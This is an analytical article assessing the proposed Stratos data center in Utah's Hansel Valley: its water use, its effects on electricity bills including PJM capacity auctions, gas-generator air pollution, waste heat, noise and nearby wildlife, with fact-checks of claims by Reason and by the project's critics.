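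The application's water figure is possible only with a design the developers have not committed to. They would have a reason to abandon that design, because evaporative cooling would get more electricity out of the same generators on hot afternoons. Even a hybrid system could use ten times as much water as the application lists. If Wilhelmsen approves the change, a binding limit on depletion with public meter readings would matter more than any estimate. The company has already promised the readings.

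Wilhelmsen also has to consider whether the applicant can pay for the works. The company has raised $20 million and is trying to raise another $30 million, Banta reported. That might cover a pipeline, but it is less than 0.1 percent of the $70 billion that a campus of this size would probably cost. Lake argued in May that the law requires the applicant to have enough money for the whole project. The developers will presumably say that they need only enough for the water works.

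Wilhelmsen will probably hold a hearing, and a decision can take up to 18 months. The losing side can then go to court, though H.B. 60 requires anyone who sues to show a particular injury of their own.

### Could opponents buy the water instead?

The Pacific Legal Foundation suggested that people who were seriously worried could buy or lease the water themselves and grant it to the lake, which Utah now counts as a beneficial use. This follows from Shawn Regan's argument in Reason for water markets. If the water is worth more in the lake than in a data center, someone should be willing to pay for it.

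Regan puts agriculture's share of water use in the American West at about 85 percent, so farmers have far more water to sell than data centers want to buy. Paying farmers for their water is fairer than taking it. If O'Leary's company consumed less than the ranch did and let the rest flow to the lake, the sale would help the ranchers, the company and the lake.

However, everyone around the lake benefits from less dust and more birds whether or not they pay, so private donors will tend to buy too little water. The state can pay on the public's behalf, and has already put $40 million into a water trust for the lake. Even in a working market, someone else has to check that each transfer leaves the same amount of water for everyone downstream, because buyers and sellers have little reason to.

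### The office-building comparison

Reason also claims that, nationally, data centers use about as much water as an office building. The Governor's Office similarly compares Stratos's water use to that of "a large office complex." The October figures for Stratos work out to about 180 gallons used up per employee per day, far more than restrooms and sinks would account for.

The national comparison is true of some data centers. *Ale vs AI*, from the data center builder Stream Data Centers, limits the comparison to large data centers with closed-loop cooling and measures water per square foot. Meta's Eagle Mountain site covers 4.5 million square feet, so it can use less water per square foot than an office building and still use much more in total.

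Water use also varies enormously between data centers. "Averages don't mean anything," the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Deseret News. Meta's site in Prineville, Oregon, is almost the same size as its site in Eagle Mountain but used about two and a half times as much water. Anderson and Stellato report that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used roughly 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's total.

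Annual totals can hide peak demand. Evaporative cooling systems need the most water on the hottest days, when everyone else does too, and a town has to build pipes and treatment plants big enough for those days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that American data centers could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030 if they keep using water at the 2024 rate. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. Stratos would avoid this problem because it wouldn't use a city system.

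### The 0.2 percent share

Regan wrote in Reason, without naming a source, that data centers account for roughly 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption, most of it at power plants. The most widely used estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is that data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons directly in 2023 and another 211 billion through the electricity they used. That total would be 0.2 percent of national consumption only if the country consumed about 313 billion gallons a day.

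That is close to the amount the United States *withdraws* from rivers, lakes and aquifers, about 322 billion gallons a day in 2015, most of which goes back. The 0.2 percent therefore appears to come from dividing water consumed by water withdrawn, which makes the share look too small. ITIF divides by total water consumed instead and gets "less than 1 percent."

Even the corrected share is small, and the Berkeley estimate may be too high. It counts evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, which would mostly happen anyway. ITIF cites government figures that exclude hydropower and are less than half as high per unit of electricity. But the Berkeley estimate leaves out power that data centers generate on site, as Stratos plans to do, and it predates most of the AI building boom. The laboratory's researchers expected direct water use to reach nearly 33 billion gallons by 2028.

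Regan is right that data centers are a minor user of water nationally. He notes that Arizona's data centers used about 905 million gallons in 2025, while golf courses around Phoenix use about 29 billion a year. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is draining the country's water supply, but it has little bearing on Hansel Valley, where the springs are small and the lake downstream is already short of water.

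## Do data centers raise other people's electricity bills?

Data centers have helped raise bills in the mid-Atlantic since 2025. In most of the country they had little effect through that year and may have lowered bills slightly. Reason fairly summarized its sources when it wrote that there is "little evidence" of an increase, but the national comparisons it cited stop at the end of 2024, before the largest known increase reached customers.

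### How a new customer can push bills up or down

A utility's fuel costs rise as it sells more electricity, but its power plants and lines cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. Regulators set rates that cover both. A new data center helps pay for those plants and lines, which lowers everyone else's share. If the existing plants and lines can't supply enough power for it, though, the utility has to build more, and other customers may pay part of the cost.

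Suppose a small utility sells 1 million megawatt-hours a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds another 500,000 megawatt-hours, and all customers pay the same rate:

| | Before | Grid has room | Grid is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plants and lines | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| New plants and lines, per year | none | $3 million | $60 million |
| Fuel | $40 million | $60 million | $60 million |
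| Total cost | $100 million | $123 million | $180 million |
| Rate per kilowatt-hour | 10 cents | 8.2 cents | 12 cents |
| Yearly bill for 10,000 kilowatt-hours | $1,000 | $820 | $1,200 |

At the old rate, the data center would pay $50 million a year and the fuel to supply it would cost $20 million, leaving $30 million for new plants and lines. Other customers' bills would fall if the new plants and lines cost less than $30 million a year and rise if they cost more.

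Regulators could bring everyone else's price back to 10 cents by charging the data center for all $60 million of new equipment plus its own fuel. More utilities are adopting special rates for data centers, and some states have pursued minimum bills or long contracts so that other customers don't pay for equipment the data centers end up not using.

A data center's effect on bills also depends on when it uses power. Utilities build for the few hottest and coldest hours of the year, so a data center that can cut back in those hours may not require new power plants. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) reports that the forecast of Texas's peak summer demand fell by 3.7 gigawatts from 2025 to 2026 because grid operators can now curtail more data centers.

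Some regions have competitive wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price paid to every plant. In those regions, a data center can raise prices even if nobody builds anything to supply it. If the wholesale price in the example rose from $40 to $50 per megawatt-hour, the original customers would pay $10 million more a year. Most of that would go to the owners of plants that were already running.

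### The evidence Reason cites

Reason took its national finding from the January version of the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The largest causes of rising rates from 2019 to 2024 were natural gas prices and spending on the grid, including spending to replace old equipment and rebuild after disasters.

The report's mid-Atlantic example is more recent. In the summer of 2025, rates rose by up to 20 percent in the area served by PJM, a grid operator covering all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, partly because of expected demand from data centers. Reason mentions the increase but not its date, so readers could easily assume that the national finding already took it into account.

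In North Dakota, rates fell by almost 1 cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024. Reason writes that data centers "were responsible" for the decrease, while the Congressional Research Service attributed only part of it to data centers and other large customers. The state had spare capacity and plenty of cheap wind power, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*, while PJM's grid was already congested. North Dakota and the PJM region resemble the cases in the last two columns of the table.

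Reason's other source is The Economist's *The data-centre backlash is brewing in America* (2025). The magazine adapted a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory model of electricity prices in each state to include data centers, and found no association between new data centers and the increase in bills from 2019 to 2024. Bills in Virginia, the state with the most new data centers, rose by less than the model projected.

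That result is striking because Virginia's data centers use so much power. The town of Ashburn's roughly 150 data centers together consume about as much electricity as Philadelphia, according to The Economist's *Were it not for data centres, prices might be even higher* (2026). But the comparison can't show what Virginians would have paid without the data centers. Developers look for places with cheap, plentiful power, so low bills may attract data centers rather than result from them.

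Reason also leaves out the warning that follows in the same paragraph of The Economist's article. The Economist called PJM the clearest sign of coming problems and reported PJM's estimate that its latest auction would raise bills by up to 5 percent.

### Did data centers actually lower rates?

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to separate cause from effect. Their study comes from EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electric companies. They needed a factor that influences where developers build data centers but has no other effect on electricity prices, and chose the length of interstate highway that federal planners drew in each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the interstates, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers.

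They estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024, after allowing for population, economic output and region. The statistical range for that reduction was 1.4 to 12.1 percent.

The published figure for a doubling of capacity is somewhat too large. The study measures capacity on a nearly logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts as 0.69 instead of 1, so its estimate implies a fall of about 2.4 percent, with a range of roughly 1 to 8 percent. Watten and colleagues also write that data centers cut the average customer's rates by 6 percent from 2019 to 2024. They based that figure on an estimate twice as large as their separate estimate for those years. Using the separate estimate would put the fall closer to 3 percent.

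Even the smaller estimates rely on the link between planned highways and data centers, which is fairly weak in the main version of the study, although the statistical range accounts for that weakness. A state with long highways may also have cheap fuel or good land for wind farms, which could lower its rates regardless of data centers. When Watten and colleagues simply compared each state with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. These results are good evidence that data centers didn't raise rates much in the average state, but weaker evidence that they lowered them.

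Comparing states can also miss price increases that spread across a shared market. States in PJM share a wholesale market, so a data center in Virginia can raise prices in Ohio and New Jersey too. If all the states in a market pay more, comparing them with each other may show little. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighboring states. They found none in a simple comparison, but the highway method was far too weak to give a useful answer.

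They also warn that the effect could reverse. Backlogs for gas turbines, transformer shortages and tariffs on solar panels make new capacity more expensive, so new power may cost more than old power on grids that have to add capacity at those prices. In a summary of the study, Watten and colleagues add that the results may not apply to bigger AI data centers.

### What happened in PJM after 2024

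PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. It uses forecasts of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. Customers can therefore start paying for a data center's expected demand before the center is built.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market, estimated that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported. About $6.2 billion of the data center share was for data centers that did not exist yet. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, also cost $16.4 billion. The monitor attributed about $6.3 billion of that to data centers, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026).

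Over four auctions, the total reached $29.4 billion. The monitor's report on the first half of 2026 put data centers' share at $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale price (Utility Dive, 2026). If a utility passed all of that on, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more. The figure covers only capacity payments, not any effect on the price of the electricity itself or the cost of power lines.

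Some headlines overstate the effect. *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reported that wholesale prices in the first quarter of 2026 were almost 76 percent higher than a year before. That increase makes up about 43 percent of the new price, so if data centers' capacity costs were 9 percent of the new price, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Data centers may also have raised the price of electricity itself, but fuel and weather affect that too.

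The monitor's figures compare what the auctions cost with what they would have cost without data center demand. This measures the effect of data centers more directly than comparing states does, but it assumes that power plant owners would have behaved much the same without that demand. It also doesn't settle who is to blame. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, points to obstacles outside the market that keep companies from adding supply quickly enough. With faster construction, the same data centers would have raised prices less.

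E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultants' review that the industry's Data Center Coalition paid for, calls data centers one of several causes of PJM's higher capacity prices. That is accurate, but PJM's market monitor estimates that data centers were responsible for about 40 percent of the cost of each of the last two auctions.

The national evidence changed less. On May 12, five days after Reason's article, the Congressional Research Service replaced the sentence Reason had quoted with newer findings from Berkeley Lab, covering 2019 through 2025. The lab still did not identify data centers as a major influence on electricity prices in most of the country. In September, Lawson and colleagues added that prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most, though in some of them prices rose or stayed the same.

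Residential electricity prices nationwide rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. This was a break from the previous five years, but the timing alone doesn't show that data centers caused it. PJM's customers will keep paying for the recent auctions until May 2029.

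### Studies that find increases

Outside PJM, researchers have measured only small price increases so far. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* reports that in markets covering about 30 states, including Texas, wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour (about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour) in the year after a data center arrived. This increase doesn't contradict the studies that find lower household rates, because wholesale prices leave out the savings from sharing the cost of lines and poles.

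The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) at Rutgers University compared household bills in ZIP codes with and without data centers. When it compared only places with similar bills beforehand, the estimated increase was about 90 cents a month, too small to distinguish from chance. But this comparison would miss most of the PJM effect, because a utility usually charges the same rates across its whole territory, so a rate increase would reach both groups of ZIP codes.

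Forecasts show larger effects. Lawson and colleagues cite a study led by North Carolina State University that projects data centers and cryptocurrency mining will raise average electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent nationally, and by up to 57 percent in some regions. A Carnegie Mellon study projects an 8 percent increase in the cost of generating electricity by 2030.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed forecast, for Texas, in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*. They modeled the effect of completing 371 announced projects by 2030, which would add 38.9 gigawatts. That is almost twice the capacity the whole country added from 2015 to 2024, according to EPRI's data. Households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May through October, or $16.40 for every 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase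 would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines.

Developers probably won't complete all 371 projects, but the increase would not shrink in proportion. With a quarter of the planned demand, the wholesale part of the increase is still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents with all the planned demand.

These forecasts apply the same two mechanisms to a grid with much less spare capacity. They don't show that earlier studies were wrong about the past, and they depend on assumptions about how fast companies can build power plants and lines and how many of the announced data centers open.

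### Is a higher bill the same kind of harm as pollution?

When a data center bids up the price of electricity, other customers lose money and the owners of power plants gain it. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. It differs from pollution because when smoke from a power plant damages someone's lungs, nobody gains what that person loses. In a competitive market, economists generally see no need to correct a pecuniary externality, because the higher price also encourages companies to build plants and customers to save power.

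Reason could therefore be right that data centers have "limited negative externalities" even if they raise some people's bills. But anyone who dismisses higher bills as a transfer of money shouldn't count lower bills as a benefit to society. When a data center helps pay for a utility's existing lines, most of the savings to other customers come from the data center's payments.

Households still have good reason to care. A family that pays $200 more a year has that much less for other things, even though a power company's shareholders gain the same amount. The family can't easily use much less electricity, and in most places it can't choose another company to run the wires. Higher rates also hurt poor households most, since electricity takes a larger share of their income.

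The economists' distinction is also harder to apply to utilities than to most businesses. If regulators make households pay for a line that only a data center needs, the data center gets its power for less than it costs to supply. Developers may then build data centers that wouldn't be worth building at the full price, which wastes resources as well as transferring money. Power plants built for data centers that never open would also waste resources, and this is a real possibility. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity due in the next year or two will open on time.

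### What on-site power changes for Stratos

Without a grid connection, the Stratos Project would not need new public power lines or new plants built by Utah's utilities. Reason's argument is well supported on this point. Utah also has no capacity auction like PJM's, so its customers wouldn't pay in advance for the project's forecast demand. But the project would not help pay for the existing grid either, so Utahns could not expect savings like those North Dakotans got.

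The project could still affect other people's bills through the gas market. American data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and gas plants supplied roughly two fifths of the country's power, which implies that about 77 terawatt-hours of the data centers' electricity came from gas. At full output, the 7.5-gigawatt version of Stratos would generate 66 terawatt-hours a year from gas. That would take nearly as much gas as power plants burned for all American data centers in 2024, or somewhat less if Stratos's plants were more efficient than average.

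That would still be only 1 or 2 percent of national gas use. Watten and colleagues expect such effects on gas prices to be small, because exports normally tie American prices to a much larger world market. But they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz left American export capacity full. When companies can't export more gas, extra demand at home raises American prices more. Prices could rise more in Utah than nationally if the project used up the region's spare pipeline capacity. Utah households would then pay more for heating as well as for electricity from gas plants.

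The developers would also compete with utilities for gas turbines, which are already in short supply. An order for several gigawatts could make other companies wait longer or pay more.

O'Leary's company could also ask for a grid connection later. Lawson and colleagues explain that some data centers with their own plants can sell spare electricity to the grid, which could lower other customers' costs when power is scarce. But the project could also rely on the grid for backup power. The first phase alone is 1.5 gigawatts, more than a third of Utah's average demand. If its generators failed on a hot afternoon, the utility would need that much spare capacity to replace them. Regulators would have to decide whether the project or other customers should pay to keep that capacity ready.

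Zhou and colleagues forecast that allowing connected gas plants next to data centers in Texas would cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. Households would still pay more, partly because the grid would still need billions of dollars of reinforcement to withstand a line failure.

Utah has made it easier for data centers to use off-grid power, and it lets utilities limit service in some cases, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025). Those rules may protect other customers, but many on-site plants may never get built. Lawson and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.2 percent of the on-site capacity announced for American data centers was running by mid-2026. If the Stratos Project's servers were ready before its generators, its developers would have a strong reason to seek power from the grid.

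## What would neighbors notice in air, heat, noise and land?

People near the Stratos Project would notice the power plant more than the servers. In his cover story, Britschgi says data centers produce "less noise, fumes, and traffic than almost any other land use." That claim fits Stratos less well because its gas generators would produce nearly all of the project's air pollution and almost half of its heat.

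### What the generators would emit

People downwind would not notice the carbon dioxide, which affects the climate equally wherever it comes from. The nitrogen oxides that form when gas burns in air do more local damage. They irritate the lungs and, in summer sunlight, help produce ozone smog. They also help form fine particles, which get deep into the lungs and, in northern Utah, build up during winter inversions, when a layer of warm air traps cold air in the valleys.

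Utah Clean Energy's *Estimated Emissions and Water Consumption from the Proposed Stratos Data Center*, from a nonprofit that promotes clean power, gives figures for 9 gigawatts of gas generation. Combined-cycle plants would emit 30.2 million tons of carbon dioxide and 1,857 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Reciprocating engines would emit 41 million tons and 12,000 tons. Over a full year's output, that is 0.38 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for combined-cycle plants and 0.52 tons for engines. The group's percentages imply that Utah now emits about 55 million tons a year. The same rates give these results for the sizes in the October plan:

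| | Carbon dioxide (million tons a year) | Compared with Utah's current total | Nitrogen oxides (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 gigawatts, combined-cycle | 5 | 9% | 310 |
| 1.5 gigawatts, engines | 7 | 12% | 2,000 |
| 7.5 gigawatts, combined-cycle | 25 | 46% | 1,550 |
| 7.5 gigawatts, engines | 34 | 62% | 10,000 |

Other estimates are similar. Kevin Perry, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, expected the state's carbon dioxide emissions to rise by more than 50 percent if the data center reached 9 gigawatts. Kiowa County Press called this an upper estimate. Grist put the increase at 64 percent. An increase of about half is therefore a reasonable estimate for the full project, while the first phase would add roughly a tenth.

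All the figures in the table assume the generators run at full power all year. If they averaged 70 percent, the 7.5-gigawatt combined-cycle version would add about a third to Utah's emissions. On the other hand, Utah Clean Energy leaves out methane that leaks from the gas supply. If someone would otherwise run the same servers on gas in another state, Utah's emissions would be lower without the project, but the world's would be about the same.

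O'Leary Digital said the plant would emit only 5 percent as much as typical gas plants, according to KSL's *Scientists raise concerns over hyperscale data center impact on ecology*. For that to be true of carbon dioxide, the plant would have to capture nearly all of it. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, suspected in May that the developers had in mind a rarely used design that burns gas in pure oxygen and leaves mostly carbon dioxide and water. But neither type of generator in the October water application captures carbon by itself. The 5 percent claim is more believable for nitrogen oxides, which good equipment can mostly remove.

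### The turbines at Colossus 2

The best recent evidence on gas generators beside a data center comes from Colossus 2, whose turbines stand in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee line. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide there. It compared early afternoons from April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years, and subtracted any change in the wider surrounding area. Within 5 kilometers of the turbines, the amount of nitrogen dioxide in the air column rose by about 49 percent, with a statistical range of roughly 26 to 74 percent.

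The turbines almost certainly caused this. The increase grew as the operator added turbines, and it extended downwind. Of 656 urban locations the team compared nationwide, none had a more unusual rise. Two ordinary gas plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. But the satellites measure all the nitrogen dioxide from the ground to the upper part of the lower atmosphere, so the figure isn't an exact measure of how much more people were breathing. The nearest recently active official monitor is 25 kilometers away.

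Utah State University's *High-Tech Growth Can Save Both Utahns’ Wallets and their Lungs* gives a higher figure, a 79 percent rise in peak concentrations immediately around an AI data center with on-site turbines. Peaks can rise more than averages do.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that particles formed from the fleet's nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. A second air-quality model gave 6.0. The first result rises to 8.5 with a newer estimate of how deadly fine particles are. None of these figures includes ozone, childhood asthma or the particles the turbines emit directly.

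The most important difference among the turbines was their pollution controls. Selective catalytic reduction mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Turbines without it generated about 78 percent of the fleet's electricity but about 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. They emitted 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.04 for the other turbines and 0.18 for the regional grid. On-site power with good controls can therefore emit less nitrogen oxide per megawatt-hour than the grid, though it releases all the exhaust in one place.

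At those rates, the 7.5-gigawatt version of Stratos would emit about 2,900 tons of nitrogen oxides a year with the catalysts and about 33,000 tons without them. From April to July, the Colossus 2 fleet emitted them at a rate of about 2,100 tons a year. By Utah Clean Energy's figures, a 1.5-gigawatt first phase running on engines would emit nearly as much as that fleet.

The remote location would help more with nitrogen dioxide than with fine particles. At Colossus 2, the rise in nitrogen dioxide fell by half within about 2.4 miles of the turbines. About 116,000 people lived in the affected area, but only a few ranchers would live that close to the generators in Hansel Valley. Fine particles take hours to form and drift much farther, so only about half of the estimated deaths were within 93 miles of the turbines. Ogden and Salt Lake City are within that distance of Hansel Valley. The death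 estimate can't simply be scaled up for Utah, because it depends on the wind and on how many people live downwind, and Utah's inversions would trap pollution in ways Mississippi's weather usually doesn't.

### What the air permit could require

The developers had not applied for the state air permit by May, and emissions depend heavily on which generators they choose. Utah Clean Energy estimates a wait of five to seven years for combined-cycle turbines, while reciprocating engines are available now. A developer in a hurry would have good reason to choose the engines, although they emit more than six times as much nitrogen oxide as the turbines.

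Colossus 2 also shows how a rush to build can weaken permitting. Mississippi required catalysts and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides for a permanent power plant at the Southaven site, but it let the "temporary" turbines run without a construction or operating permit. Qiang and colleagues calculate that catalysts on new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times their cost over 30 years, but would cost more than they saved if used only for a single temporary stay. Nobody has proposed temporary turbines for Stratos, but they would be tempting if the servers were ready before the permanent plant.

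In the spring, the federal Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting developers start construction before they have an air permit. UPHE, a Utah doctors' group that opposes the project, told supporters about the proposal in *Box Elder County is Facing One of the Worst Proposals* (2026). Its concern is reasonable, because regulators will find it harder to demand a different design once construction has started.

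### "23 atom bombs"

The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘So much worse than I even thought’* (2026), published on May 7, the same day as Reason's article, gives Davies's estimate of the project's heat. He adds the heat from the servers to the heat from the power plant. The servers turn essentially all of their 9 gigawatts of electricity into heat. A plant that is 55 percent efficient has to burn about 16.4 gigawatts of gas to supply them, so another 7.4 gigawatts escapes as heat at the plant.

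Sixteen gigawatts of heat over 24 hours is 384 gigawatt-hours. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, or 17.4 gigawatt-hours, so the heat equals about 22 such bombs a day. A slightly lower estimate of the bomb's energy gives Davies's 23. Davies's arithmetic is correct for the 9-gigawatt version at full power. The 7.5-gigawatt version would produce the heat of about 19 bombs a day, and the first phase about 4.

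MIDA replied that the estimate was for the finished project and that the early phases would give off much less heat, according to the automated fact-checking site Lenz's summary of a report in the newspaper Metro. That is true but doesn't contradict the calculation. O'Leary, playing down environmental concerns that week, said he was the only data center developer with a degree in environmental studies, according to Fox 13's *USU professor warns Box Elder Co. data center could release*. The wind and solar power he has suggested would avoid the gas plant's waste heat but not the 9 gigawatts of heat from the servers.

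Bombs are still a bad unit for measuring this heat, because a bomb releases its energy almost instantly and a data center spreads the same amount over a day. Masley points out in *Let's not compare data center heat exhaust to nuclear bombs* that the sun delivers about 43 bombs' worth of heat to the ground in Washington, D.C., every day. The original project area was about the same size as Washington. Sunlight is a more useful comparison, but it doesn't make the project look harmless. The 9-gigawatt version would add about half as much heat as the sun does over all 40,000 acres.

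### How much warmer would the valley get?

The energy total alone doesn't determine how much temperatures would rise. Davies estimated 5°F of daytime warming in most accounts, but the published estimates for the night vary widely. The Salt Lake Tribune reported up to 28°F. In a press release dated the same day, quoted by Lenz, the nonprofit Grow the Flow, which publicized the analysis, gave a range of 8 to 12°F. KSL then reported a rise of 8 degrees, and more than 20 during evening inversions. By late May Davies was estimating 10 to 12°F at night, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah residents gear up to fight against Box Elder data center plans* (2026). The New Republic's *This Data Center Is Everything That Everyone Hates About AI* later repeated the 28°F figure without the lower ones.

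KSL and Utah Public Radio reported these temperatures without the assumptions about wind and mixing behind them, and those assumptions matter a great deal. Wind carries the heat away, so the warming depends on how much air it flows into. The average warming in degrees Celsius is the heat output in watts divided by the volume of air passing each second (width times depth times wind speed, in meters) and by about 1,045, the joules needed to warm a cubic meter of air by one degree at this altitude. For illustration, suppose the heat spreads evenly through air moving across a valley six miles wide:

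| | Wind | Depth of air that mixes | Warming, 9 gigawatts | Warming, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breezy afternoon | 7 mph | 3,000 feet | 1°F | 0.2°F |
| Calm night | 3 mph | 700 feet | 10°F | 1.7°F |
| Very still night with an inversion | 2 mph | 400 feet | 26°F | 4.5°F |

These conditions are made up, not measured in Hansel Valley, but they show that the same amount of heat can produce either 10°F or 28°F. The 28°F figure requires unusually still, shallow air. Even then, it is probably too high for the valley as a whole, because hot exhaust rises and would carry some of the heat above the trapped layer. The daytime estimate of 5°F also requires much less mixing than the table's breezy afternoon would have.

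Masley used a different method, based on how much energy use warms cities, and estimated about 4.3°F of warming on the project's own land. This method extends urban results to a site that gives off about six times as much heat as Washington. The estimate also depends on how large an area the heat is averaged over. Since O'Leary gave up half the land, the same method would give about twice the warming on the rest, even if the generators and servers stayed the same.

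Wei Zhang, a climate scientist at Utah State University, thought the data center's heat could create its own local air circulation. KSL's *Proposed mega data center draws concerns over 'heat island effect'* reported that a rise of 3 or 4 degrees could be enough to change winds and possibly storms, though Zhang said the exact effect was unclear. A detailed weather simulation could test this once the developers say where the generators and cooling fans will go.

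Measurements from operating data centers are much lower, but those sites are also much smaller. In the summer and fall of 2025, Arizona State University researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, ranging from 36 to 169 megawatts, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Air downwind averaged 1.3 to 1.6°F warmer than air upwind, with a maximum difference of 4°F. They detected the warming up to a third of a mile away. At full size, the Stratos Project would give off 80 to 95 times as much heat as the largest of the four, though from many buildings spread over a wide area.

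Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune on a University of Cambridge working paper that found significant warming around data centers more generally. The paper used land surface temperatures from NASA, which are a poor guide to the heat coming from servers. Judge (2026) explains in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that ordinary heat islands come mostly from roofs and roads absorbing sunlight. A dark warehouse with no servers would also have a hotter surface than the field it replaced. The Phoenix team avoided much of this problem by comparing air temperatures upwind and downwind at the same time.

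Warmer nights could affect plants and animals even where nobody lives. Davies told the Utah forum that a rise of 10 or 12°F would probably suppress the nightly dew, which he called a major source of moisture for the valley's wildlife and vegetation. Ben Abbott, the Brigham Young University ecologist, compared the change to the difference between Utah's climate and the Sahara's. He had reviewed Davies's estimates, but he also directs Grow the Flow, so he isn't a fully independent reviewer. His comparison only makes sense if the warming regularly came close to the highest estimate. Davies was more careful, telling The Salt Lake Tribune, "Maybe I'm getting something wrong here."

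### Noise, hum and vibration

Each increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, and most people hear it as about twice as loud. Britschgi puts the hum of a data center at 40 to 59 decibels, so the loud end of his range has about 80 times the energy of the quiet end. He writes that the hum is "well within existing noise limits," but 59 decibels would exceed the 55-decibel limit in Loudoun County and the identical limit in the terms Box Elder County negotiated for the Stratos Project.

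Most of the readings near data centers come from residents, officials and reporters. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) collected these, among others:

| Site | Reported sound level (decibels) | What people hear |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling, Loudoun County, Virginia, with on-site gas turbines | 51 to 53 at a home's property line | Hum and low-frequency vibration |
| Southaven, Mississippi, with on-site gas turbines | 39 to 70 in the mayor's readings | A high whine, a rumble and a hum |
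| Chandler, Arizona | About 45 to 50 in the area around data centers | A steady tone |

Residents of Southaven reported outdoor noise in the 70-decibel range. The mayor says the site has complied with the rules since the company reduced the noise, but residents dispute this. Journalists' later spot checks ranged from 42 to 65 decibels.

Neighbors in Sterling are unhappy even though the noise readings are within the limit. Part of the reason may be that most limits use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which give low notes less weight because human hearing is less sensitive to them. At a data center near Williston, North Dakota, a consultancy identified a low tone of 118 hertz. That fits a six-bladed fan turning 1,180 times a minute, which would produce 118 pulses a second. A-weighting takes about 17 decibels off a tone that low, so 65 decibels of it would count as 48. A steady tone can also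 be more annoying than traffic noise at the same reading, and low notes pass through walls more easily than high ones.

Britschgi lists other complaints from Loudoun's neighbors, including the look of the buildings, glare from their white walls and noise that scares away birds. He thinks such complaints show how little harm data centers do. That is a reasonable response to glare, but it is less convincing for Greg Pirio, the Sterling resident who loses sleep because of gas turbines. The turbines are also the most relevant part of Loudoun's experience for Utah, because the Utah project would generate its own power, while most data centers buy theirs.

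Stratos would have far more machinery than the Sterling site. Logan Mitchell, a climate scientist at Utah Clean Energy, told The Salt Lake Tribune that powering the whole project would take around 3,600 industrial gas generators. At the same rate, the first phase would need about 600. Fifteen equally loud power plants at the same distance from a listener would be about 12 decibels louder than one, but these would be spread out, and sound in open country drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the project just met the 55-decibel limit half a mile away, the level would be about 43 decibels at two miles and 31 at eight. Low-pitched noise would carry farther, especially on still nights when an inversion bends sound back toward the ground. The valley is almost silent now, so a rancher might hear the plant from several miles away even if it met the limit.

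How much the noise would bother people is uncertain. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) found few systematic studies of data center noise, although neighbors commonly describe a continuous "hum" or "drone." Sound measurements in Hansel Valley before construction would make later complaints much easier to check. They should include low frequencies and be taken both day and night.

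### Birds and cattle

Reporters for The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) saw meadowlarks, water birds, dragonflies and minnows around the freshwater springs at the Locomotive Springs waterfowl area in June and July.

The land O'Leary kept when he dropped the area around the springs also has water. Bar H Ranch has springs and a stream bed on the western part of the roughly 10,000 acres where the data center would go. In June, waterfowl were using the channel while cattle grazed nearby. Construction there could disturb birds directly, in addition to any effect from moving the ranch's water.

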